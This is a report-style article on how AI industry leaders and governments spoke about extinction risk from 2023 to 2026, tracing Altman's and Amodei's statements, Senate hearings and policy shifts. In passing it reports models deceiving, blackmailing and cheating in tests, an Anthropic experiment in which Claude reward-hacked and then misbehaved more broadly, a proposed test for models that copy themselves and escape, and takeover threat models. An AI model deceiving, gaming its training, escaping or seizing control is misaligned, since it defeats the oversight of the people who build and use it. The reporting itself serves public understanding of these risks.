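# The retreat from extinction warnings in AI industry and policy after 2023

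## What was said about extinction in 2023

Extinction warnings about artificial intelligence are public claims that the technology could kill every human being. Researchers had debated the idea for years, but it became front-page news in 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed such a warning. These companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Several governments also spoke of possible catastrophe that year. In 2024 and 2025, talk of growth, national competition and security replaced much of this discussion, although independent researchers kept warning. In the second half of 2026 the warnings returned, this time from inside the companies.

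People who give these warnings usually mean one of two dangers, and an executive can take one seriously without worrying about the other. In misalignment, developers build a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work), fail to give it the aims they intended, and cannot stop it. In misuse, the system follows instructions, and the danger comes from whoever gives them, such as a terrorist who wants a pathogen or a state at war.

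### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came first. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence, published this open letter with the date 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and would not cover other AI research. If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm.

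The Decoder reported that Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and three DeepMind researchers signed the open letter. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*. Mila counts 31,810 signatures in all.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single sentence states that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority for the whole world, on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to entire societies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Other signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Bill Gates; the American congressman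 Ted Lieu; Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz; and academics at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Leaders from Meta did not sign, as the center pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The center deliberately kept the text short. Its staff thought many experts found it hard to voice such fears, and wanted these experts to see how many others shared their concerns. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, announced the sentence on the web forum LessWrong in *Statement on AI Extinction* and hoped it would bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming eccentric. In the press release, he urged the AI industry and governments to confront the threat that future systems could pose to human existence while also dealing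 with immediate risks such as malicious use and misinformation. Some readers suspected that the warning was a sales pitch. The same day, the Los Angeles Times ran *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) under a headline that asked whether it was a marketing ploy.

The body of the March letter does not contain the word "extinction". Its signatories asked whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". They also demanded that companies immediately pause for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify. The May sentence mentions extinction but includes no demand, so a chief executive could sign it and still start a larger training run without breaking his word. Bengio and Russell signed both texts, which shows that the same belief can lead someone to sign either.

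### What the terms mean

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk | The possibility that AI causes the death of all humans |
| Existential risk | The wider class that includes extinction and any permanent, irreversible loss of humanity's future or control over it |
| Catastrophic risk | Large-scale harm short of extinction; lawmakers often define it by a number of deaths or an amount of damage |
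| Loss of control | A situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it |
| p(doom) | A person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster; speakers define the outcome and the period differently |

Speakers rarely keep to one description of the risk, and Altman changed his twice in five months. In January 2023 he said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". In May he told a Senate subcommittee only that the technology could go "quite wrong". That milder testimony did not yet mark a retreat, because two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece in Capital Brief, quotes all three.

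Some speakers use risk terms in their own way. In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called AI an "existential risk" and explained that he meant "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed" (quoted by the journalist Garrison Lovely in *A compilation of tech executives*). By the definitions in the table above, that is a catastrophic risk. Schmidt was also talking mainly about misuse.

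Reporters also change the terms. In October 2023 a podcast host asked Amodei for his p(doom), and he gave a 10 to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That figure included a fault in the model itself, misuse by people or states, conflict caused by AI, and a society that cannot cope. He gave no time frame. Four months later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) gave the same 10% to 25% as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity", though some of what Amodei had counted would leave most people alive. A reader who takes the Axios wording as the baseline and then finds Amodei speaking of "civilizational" harm will wrongly conclude that he softened his warning.

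### The executives who did not join in

Alarm about extinction was never general in 2023, even among the people who stood to build or sell AI. Lovely made his compilation after writing about the theory that large technology companies had manufactured the talk of doom, and he chose remarks relevant to that theory. The compilation therefore shows the range of opinion among executives, but it is little help in judging how often each of them raised the subject.

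Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Nadella wanted the abundance it might bring to the world's eight billion people. Two of his most senior technologists had signed the extinction statement the month before, so Microsoft's leaders did not share a single view in 2023.

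Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large models. In a November 2023 profile in the *New Yorker*, which Lovely excerpts, he compared the technology to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. He sounded more serious when asked about risks after a talk. He described a "doomsday" AI that taught itself and pressed buttons on its own, and said that no AI should learn "without a human in the loop". Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, mostly avoided the subject. His April 2024 letter to shareholders promised benefits that would "astound us all" but did not mention extinction, so his opinion of it is unknown.

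In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical". In mid-2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had spent a good deal of time on the question, that nobody was yet close to superintelligence, and that too much attention to remote dangers could distract companies from fraud and scams. He thought policymakers should worry more about a system's autonomy than its intelligence. In April 2024 he said that nothing the field would build "in the next year" would come close to posing an existential risk. By limiting his claim to the near term, he conceded more than he had in 2016, although other executives were by then beginning to play down the risk.

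Bezos moved in the same direction. In 2018 he called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". In December 2023 he said, in a remark Lovely quotes, that AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos* shows that he granted a moment later that "it is a valid debate", though he thought the worriers overlooked how much AI might help humanity avoid destroying itself by other means. He had also just said that quite ordinary machine learning could produce terribly destructive weapons.

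Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told a Senate briefing that she did not think AI was an existential risk to humanity and that the United States did not need to license it, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*.

Sundar Pichai of Google came closer than any of these to sharing the alarm. In April 2023 the CBS correspondent Scott Pelley asked him about the downsides of AI, and Pichai answered that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". In a voice-over, Pelley then explained this as losing control over disinformation and fake images, a much smaller worry.

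Executives who dismissed the danger in 2023 had given no warning to retreat from, so when Huang or Nadella praises AI's benefits in 2025, he is continuing as before. Only the cases of people and institutions that did give a warning can show whether there was a retreat.

### Four measures

A retreat can occur in stated belief, wording, prominence, and commitments or policy. Stated belief is what a person says they think will happen, ideally with a number, an outcome and a period. Wording is which of the terms in the table they use. Prominence is how often they give the warning, how early it comes in a speech or document, and how many people hear it. Commitments or policy includes company promises and government laws.

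The way someone talks about extinction risk, the policies they support and the probability they assign to it can change separately. In November 2024 an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom) again. He said "I never liked those words", offered no new figure, and added that the last thing anyone should want was to slow down. Lovely correctly takes the exchange as a sign that Amodei was changing his public emphasis. Amodei's wording had clearly changed, and his remark about slowing down bears on policy. The exchange doesn't show whether his estimate had changed, since he could have dropped an awkward phrase and kept the same estimate.

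That spring, months of AI briefings led by Senator Chuck Schumer resulted in a bipartisan road map. By Roll Call's count, the road map and its supporting material touched on existential risk only once, in a remark that some participants feared "severe harm". Yet a month before the road map appeared, Mitt Romney and three other senators had proposed fairly strict federal oversight of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney himself doubted that the proposal would pass in an election year.

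Commitments can also weaken while belief holds steady or grows. A company may abandon its promise to slow down because it takes the danger seriously and fears a reckless rival. A signatory who stops repeating the May 2023 sentence has broken no commitment, because the sentence contained none. The evidence for a real change of mind is much stronger when all four measures fall in the same person over the same months, although a speaker who has only decided to sound less worried might produce a similar record.

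What people say also depends on the question and the audience. Nadella answered two different questions in 2023, so his answers do not necessarily show a change of heart. In February a CBS interviewer asked him whether AI might mean "lights out for humanity", and he called runaway AI "a real problem" if it happened. By June he was not at all worried, but WIRED had asked him whether superintelligence would arrive. People also speak differently to shareholders than they do under oath to a Senate panel, and a declaration that dozens of governments must all accept will be blander than one person's essay. It therefore makes sense to compare testimony with testimony, and one summit's declaration with the next summit's.

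Rachel Leach (2026) studied one such setting in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysing six hearings on AI that a single Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She examined how the technology industry, which supplied most of the witnesses, shaped senators' understanding of AI. The hearings ranged from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes, and a witness at the journalism hearing had little reason to bring up human extinction. A fair comparison therefore has to match the subject as well as the setting.

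### Outline of events, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- May 2023: Altman testifies to the Senate; the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- October and November 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI, and governments adopt the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit, in England.
- May 2024: Schumer's group issues its road map; governments and companies meet at the second summit, in Seoul.
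- September and October 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic AI harm. Altman and Amodei each publish an essay on the good that AI could do.
- January and February 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order, scientists publish the first full International AI Safety Report, and the summit series moves to Paris.
- Autumn 2025: the Future of Life Institute issues a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. It has since gathered more than 134,000 signatures.
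- February 2026: the summit series reaches New Delhi.
- From July 2026: extinction warnings return, many of them from people who work at the laboratories.

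## OpenAI and Sam Altman

Altman's views are easier to trace over time than those of most people who signed the extinction statement, because he wrote about machine intelligence before OpenAI existed, testified to the Senate twice, two years apart, and publishes essays under his own name. His public statements became more hopeful over the decade. His position on regulation changed more sharply than his language about danger, partly because he said less about extinction to senators in 2023 than people later remembered.

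### Altman's fears in 2015

Altman published the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was founded, when he was running Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups. The first section, "Why you should fear machine intelligence", begins by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman thought some other disasters were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate. He ranked machine intelligence above them because they were unlikely to kill everyone. He had planned to write only about what to do, but people who read his drafts convinced him to explain first why anyone should be afraid.

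*Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes him joking at an Airbnb conference that June that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The joke shouldn't be read as a probability estimate, but in the same interview he said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and he had recently invested in a company that did such research.

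### The Senate hearing of May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript of Altman's testimony on 16 May 2023, shows that senators introduced the idea of extinction in two of the hearing's starkest exchanges. Later accounts often credit Altman with warning of extinction in 2023.

In his opening statement, Altman told the subcommittee that AI could improve nearly every aspect of life but also created "serious risks we have to work together to manage". He said he believed that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released so far "vastly outweigh the risks".

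Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, then read out the 2015 sentence about humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. The 2015 post was about human extinction, but Altman did not correct him and talked about employment instead. He described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature" and predicted that the jobs of the future would be better than today's.

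Another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. Blumenthal then let Altman answer again. Altman said that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that the technology could go "quite wrong".

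Later Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to "kill all of us and hurt us the entire time that we are dying". Kennedy's scenario, like Blumenthal's quotation, came from a senator and is not part of Altman's testimony. The Future of Life Institute, in a comparison of how AI companies talk about extreme risks, lists "human extinction" among Altman's early concerns but gives no source for the phrase. Altman did endorse the word "extinction" two weeks after the hearing, when he signed the statement that contains it.

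His policy requests were much stronger than his language. Kennedy wanted two or three specific reforms, in plain English, and Altman gave him three:

1. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. A model would have to pass set safety tests before release. Altman's example was a test of whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
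3. Independent experts would audit models against these standards, so that the public did not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

Altman linked the second request to Kennedy's scenario. He used technical language, but a test of whether an AI system can copy itself and escape is a test for loss of control, so he took that danger seriously enough to propose a law about it.

Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business, and Altman said it clearly should. Altman also thought the United States should lead in setting international standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman was asking for more regulation than IBM, whose witness, Christina Montgomery, did not want a new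 agency.

Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a broad technology. Altman told her that he wanted licensing for the approach to AGI, which he thought might take a long time, and not for what models could already do.

Much of his testimony concerned nearer-term problems. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about elections, Altman called AI's ability to manipulate and persuade people one of his "areas of greatest concern". He also argued that developers should build powerful AI with democratic values in mind and that "U.S. leadership is critical", a theme that dominated his testimony two years later.

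### OpenAI's posts and Altman's essays

OpenAI was blunter in its 2023 writing than its chief executive was at the hearing. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI promised in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* to proceed as if the risks were "existential". In another post that year, on governing superintelligence, it called for global coordination and an agency to "focus on reducing existential risk". When it introduced its research on controlling superintelligence, also that year, OpenAI admitted that it had no solution for steering such a system and "preventing it from going rogue".

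Altman was more cheerful in an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November. He said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and that humanity was heading towards "the best world ever". This was consistent with the statement he had signed in May, since someone can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to guard against it, as many people do with nuclear war. But it was much more optimistic than his 2015 joke, and he said it a year before Donald Trump won the 2024 election.

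Altman's September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, does not mention extinction. The downside it spells out is "significant change in labor markets (good and bad)", though Altman expected most jobs to change more slowly than most people think. OpenAI had already opposed California's SB 1047.

The omission may show only what Altman preferred to discuss, since he chose the essay's subject himself. An interview with Fox News in late 2024 is better evidence, because the interviewer asked him directly about loss of control. The interviewer said many people worried that AI would make its own decisions and tell humans they were no longer in charge. Altman answered that this did not seem to be "where things are heading". Asked what would happen if the tool decided to take over, he compared AI with the internet and with society as a whole. He argued that both were already smarter than any one person,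 and that people would know how to deal with such things as long as the playing field stayed reasonably level.

In 2015 Altman feared AI itself, but by late 2024 he was talking about how people share power. The comparison to the internet also avoids the main objection, because the internet has no aims of its own and people who fear misalignment expect a superintelligence to pursue its own.

He took a similar tone in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay named after the point at which AI begins to advance faster than people can foresee. In the passages that the Future of Life Institute quotes, Altman predicts that people will find the singularity "impressive but manageable" as they live through it, partly because society is inventive and adjusts fast to change. The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence and chose these extracts itself, so they are a poor guide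 to the balance of the whole essay. Its own verdicts on Altman were mild, however. In the summer of 2025 it judged that his communications were becoming "slightly more optimistic", and in a later update it found that he appeared "to have tempered his warnings".

### The Senate hearing of May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time to testify before the Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". It was his first appearance before Congress since the 2023 hearing. Executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave testified with him. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential".

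The 2023 hearing was about rules for AI and this one was about competition with China, so a change in tone between the two proves little. Altman's answers on regulation are a fairer comparison, because senators asked him about it both times.

| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | An agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke a licence | A "heavy-handed" system of prior approval, as Senator Ted Cruz put it, would be "disastrous" |
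| Safety standards | A model should have to pass specific tests before release | Industry should work out the standards; a government body could then adopt them |
| Outside checks | The law should require independent audits | Voluntary independent evaluations are "very important" |
| The rest of the world | The United States should lead the way to international standards | The whole world should use American chips and AI services |
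| Arrival of AGI | It "may take a long time" | OpenAI is confident of reaching it during President Trump's term |

Tech Policy Press published the text of the hearing as Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). In his introduction, Lima-Strong noted a shift in posture among industry leaders such as Altman, and reported that Altman had called it "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before release. But Altman was answering a narrower question from Cruz, who had asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Few witnesses would have endorsed a process described as heavy-handed, and Altman was rejecting government approval, not testing by the companies themselves. Later in the hearing, he told Senator John Hickenlooper that outside testers had found many problems that OpenAI needed to fix.

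Even so, a licence is a form of prior approval, and in 2023 Altman had suggested that the government might require one for the "development and release" of models above a certain threshold. The question in 2025 was loaded, but in his answer he rejected much of what he had once proposed.

He gave practical reasons. He said that a company needs computing power, algorithms and data to build the best models, and that rules restricting any of these could let foreign competitors take the market. He also told the committee that OpenAI's staff had a running joke about launching new features everywhere except the EU and a handful of other countries, where a model had to go through a long process before release.

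Altman supported some regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough for now, Altman replied, "No, I think some policy is good." He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation based on the level of risk "makes a lot of sense". But he was wary even of voluntary measures. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set standards. The other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

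Altman told Schatz at the hearing that he had become more afraid that policy would go too far as he had "learned more about how the world works". In other words, he had changed his mind about government, but he did not claim to have discovered that powerful AI was safer than he had thought in 2023.

Altman was also much more confident that AGI would arrive soon. In 2023 he had told Hirono that licensing was for the approach to AGI. Two years later, in his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) expected AGI before Trump left office, or by January 2029. By the reasoning he gave Hirono, the case for a licensing agency had become stronger. He may have concluded that such an agency would be too slow, or that delay would help China. Either would be a serious argument against the agency, but neither answers his original concern about how to handle the systems that would come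 next.

Altman's written statement has three sentences on safety. He wrote that AGI will not reach its full potential "unless it's safe", and that the same abilities that help scientists will "create new risk areas". He said OpenAI therefore relentlessly attacks its own models to find their faults and leads the industry in transparency. He expected the good to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". The statement mentions neither catastrophe nor extinction. Its most urgent language is about rivalry between states. Altman wrote that "the stakes could not be higher" in a contest between American-led AI and an authoritarian version.

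Altman's 2025 statement also gives safety less prominence than his 2023 testimony did. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) traced OpenAI's founding to a belief in "safe and beneficial AI" and said that the company's mission and charter committed it to "maximizing the safety of AI systems". The 2025 statement describes the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and turns to safety three paragraphs later. Near the end, Altman discusses Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build American data centres.

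In his spoken remarks, Altman did discuss harm to users. He said children had not been protected well in the internet age, and he agreed with Senator Bernie Moreno that he did not want a child's best friend to be a chatbot. He also wanted to "watch very carefully" people's growing reliance on AI for emotional support. These worries were reasonable, but they have little to do with an AI that escapes human control.

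### What OpenAI still conceded

OpenAI published its clearest warning of this period in November 2025, six months after the second hearing. In *AI progress and recommendations*, a post that the Future of Life Institute quotes at length, the company wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". It thought safety research could help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI came closer to being able to improve itself repeatedly. It added that "obviously" nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it, which would take more technical work.

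This passage contradicts the simple claim that OpenAI had stopped believing in the danger. "Catastrophic" is weaker than the "existential" of 2023, but the company was describing the same problem, a superintelligence that its makers cannot control. It also raised the possibility of a general slowdown, which Altman would support in September 2026.

The passage was also more cautious about remedies than OpenAI had been in 2023. OpenAI described a slowdown as a subject for "global decisions", but did not say what finding would justify one or promise to slow its own work. It also said that nobody should deploy an uncontrollable superintelligence, which committed it to little because nobody yet claimed to have built a superintelligence.

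The November post also shows why it is risky to judge OpenAI by Altman's public appearances alone. In it, the company's policy writers returned to the subject, although his May testimony and June essay had suggested that OpenAI would drop it. The post probably reached far fewer people than a televised Senate hearing.

### Lehane's appeal in April 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, asked the industry to change how it talked about AI. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences".

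An attack on Altman's home had just made the subject urgent. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reported that a 20-year-old man had travelled from Texas to San Francisco the week before and allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate. The authorities found a manifesto in which the suspect threatened murder and warned that AI would drive humanity extinct. In a separate attack, someone fired 13 bullets into the house of an Indiana city councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a "no data centers" sign at the door.

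Lehane criticised people who promised that everybody would soon live by the beach and paint watercolours. He also criticised the "doomers", who he said had a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He wanted OpenAI and its competitors to explain why AI would be "really good" for people, their families and society.

Lehane, a policy chief, had an obvious reason to ask for calmer language after an attack on his employer's home, so his request is not evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is. The request also covered more than extinction. Angelo set the remarks beside predictions of mass unemployment by Amodei and by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and Lehane complained of "extreme things" that people had forecast but that had not come true. That complaint fits forecasts about jobs better, because they often come with a date. The extinction warnings concern systems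 more powerful than any that existed when people gave them, so they could not yet have failed in the same way.

Executives were also softening their talk of unemployment. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* notes that in 2025 Lehane himself had wanted the industry to "really be straight up" about which groups of workers might lose their jobs. Altman told The Atlantic in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". In 2026 he told Reuters that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong".

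Altman's remark to Reuters is an example of changing one's mind based on evidence. He compared his earlier prediction with what had happened and admitted he had been wrong. His replies to Fox News and Schatz do not similarly explain why superintelligence should frighten people less now than it frightened him in 2015, though he may have had good reasons that he did not give.

### What had moved by June 2026

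Altman's position on policy had changed the most. Between his two Senate appearances, he went from requesting a licensing agency to opposing prior approval, and from supporting compulsory audits to supporting voluntary ones. He still accepted some regulation. Senators asked about regulation at both hearings, so the difference in setting cannot explain the whole change.

Altman's wording had also softened, and his warnings had become less prominent. The change in wording is less clear, because the existential language of 2023 came mainly from OpenAI's posts and the statement he signed, and his testimony under oath was mild even then. His 2015 post mentioned the danger to humanity in its first sentence, but by May 2025 safety of any kind got only a short paragraph in a long statement about infrastructure and national leadership. OpenAI's November post partly reversed the trend in wording, but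 five months later Lehane was asking the whole industry for a brighter message.

Altman's belief is the hardest to measure because he attached no probability to any of these statements. By November 2023 he had become more optimistic and said that he did not expect extinction. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year, and in May 2025 Altman told the Senate that he no longer wanted the kind of prior approval he had once proposed to contain the risks of superintelligence. His optimism came before the change in policy but cannot fully explain it, because OpenAI still considered those risks potentially catastrophic in November 2025.

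## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Other people who gave warnings in 2023 did not follow Altman's course. Dario Amodei of Anthropic kept warning, and in January 2026 he wrote that the danger had come closer. A month later, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind changed his message little, but he gave it mostly in interviews, and the head of Google talked about opportunity. Elon Musk kept quoting alarming odds while building his own AI company, xAI.

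### An outside comparison

The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, also publishes an index of how AI companies handle safety. One indicator covers what companies tell the public about extreme risks. For each of eight companies, the institute collected official posts, leaders' remarks and signatures on the extinction statement, then summarized how often the company and its leaders raise the subject. It wrote most of these summaries in the summer of 2025 and updated several that autumn.

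| Company | Official communications | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regularly raise extreme risks | Regularly raise them, on their own initiative |
| OpenAI | Sometimes raise them | Sometimes raise them; Altman has become more optimistic |
| Google DeepMind | Rarely mention them | DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss them in interviews; Google's do not |
| xAI | Do not discuss them | Musk has a long record of raising concerns |
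| Meta | Rarely address them | Zuckerberg and the scientist Yann LeCun argue against existential fears |
| Z.ai (China) | Do not discuss them | Increasingly active; the chief executive signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence |
| DeepSeek (China) | Researchers and policy staff have begun to engage | The chief executive rarely speaks in public |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Rarely engage | Rarely engage |

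The indicator covers only prominence, one of the four measures. A company can do well on it while weakening its safety policy, and executives who sincerely doubt the danger will do badly. LeCun, for example, gave no warning because he saw no danger. He called the fear of an existential threat "complete B.S." and wanted to see the first hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before he worried about superintelligence.

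### Why Amodei wrote about benefits

In October 2024, a few weeks after Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a much longer essay on the good that AI could do. It began with the dangers. Amodei wrote that he and Anthropic would probably keep talking "a lot about risks", and that some people had therefore taken him for a "doomer". He rejected the label and explained that he focused on risks because they were the only obstacle to a very good future for humanity. He thought most people underestimated both how good and how bad AI could be.

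He wrote about benefits because he thought fear alone would not motivate people enough. They needed an outcome worth fighting for, one that would leave everyone better off and was attractive enough to make them set their quarrels aside. "We need hope as well," he wrote. Later he added that, oddly, neither AI enthusiasts nor safety advocates had offered people anything so inspiring.

The hopes in the essay depend on what Amodei calls "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 and might then make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in five to ten years.

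Fifteen months later Amodei copied this definition into an essay about the dangers of AI. A system that could do a century of biology in a decade could also do great harm, so his optimism about the benefits doesn't show that he had become less afraid.

### The warnings of 2025

In February 2025 Amodei called the Paris AI summit a "missed opportunity" and said several topics needed "greater focus and urgency" because the technology was moving fast. The same month, Business Insider quoted him saying that Anthropic worried mostly about misuse and AI acting on its own, which could threaten "the lives of millions of people". In this report's terms, that is a catastrophic risk but not necessarily an existential one. The Future of Life Institute cites both remarks as evidence that he is explicit about extreme risks.

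Amodei gave a number again in 2025, when he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to its September 2026 article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He had said 10 to 25% in October 2023 and declined to give a figure in November 2024. The 2025 figure is at the top of his earlier range, but he described the outcome more loosely, so it doesn't show that his estimate had risen. Still, the figure makes it unlikely that he avoided the question in 2024 because he had stopped worrying.

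In July 2023 he warned Congress that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two to three years. By February 2026, when most of that time had passed, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. The tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported was also inconclusive. This evidence left it unclear whether his forecast had come true.

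Some of Amodei's warnings in 2025 were about unemployment rather than catastrophe. In May he told television viewers that he was "raising the alarm" about it, after predicting that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. In October he issued a statement on Anthropic's commitment to American leadership in AI, a theme that Altman had stressed before the Senate, but he also promised in it to speak honestly about both risks and benefits.

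### The essay of January 2026

Amodei gave his fullest warning in January 2026, in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Politicians had meanwhile turned to AI's opportunities, and he complained that some American policymakers denied that it posed any risks. Axios, with which he shared the essay before publication, described him as "one of the most vocal moguls about AI risk".

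He blamed the backlash on some of the people who had warned before him. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent. He argued that they made a backlash inevitable by using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

The essay covers five dangers: AI that acts against human interests, terrorism, a dictator or company seizing power, economic upheaval, and the side effects of very rapid change. Amodei explained his view of the first, which includes misalignment, by rejecting two simpler positions.

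Amodei rejected the argument that training AI to follow instructions prevents it from turning on humans. He said that models had already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests, and that developers do not fully control what models learn.

Amodei disagreed with people who think disaster is inevitable. They argue that power helps with almost any goal, so a model that practises a huge variety of tasks will learn to seek it. Once the model is capable enough, it will take control of the world and perhaps destroy humanity along the way. Amodei thought this argument wrongly assumed that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. His researchers had found that models instead pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among them.

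Amodei's own argument relies on fewer assumptions. He argued that AI models behave strangely for many reasons, and that some of this behaviour will be both persistent and destructive. He expected the damage to grow as models become more capable, and perhaps eventually to extend to humanity as a whole. A model might decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or believe that it is playing a video game and must defeat every other player. Amodei denied that misalignment was inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but considered it a real risk. He wrote about extermination far more plainly than Altman had in his second Senate testimony.

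Critics say that such experiments trap a model in an artificial situation and then treat its bad behaviour as a discovery. Amodei replied that real training may contain similar traps that nobody notices in time. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and began to misbehave in other ways. The critics' objection is weaker here because Anthropic used its real training environments. Such results show that models can go wrong in ways their developers did not expect, but not how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei said that he did not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

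He favoured modest policies, such as laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He wanted stronger rules only if stronger evidence of danger appeared. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it much, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would soon build the same thing, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. He thought a slight slowdown was possible if democracies denied their rivals advanced chips and used the few years this gained to build AI more carefully.

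Amodei sounded more worried in 2026 than Altman had before the Senate in 2023, but he asked for less. Altman had wanted a federal agency with the power to refuse licences. Amodei changed his position on speed in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

The commentator thezvi wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the January essay was "entirely consistent" with what Amodei had said and done before. Amodei's beliefs had stayed consistent, but his wording had become more explicit. He also made the warning more prominent by giving the essay to a news outlet in advance, while Anthropic's commitments changed in the other direction.

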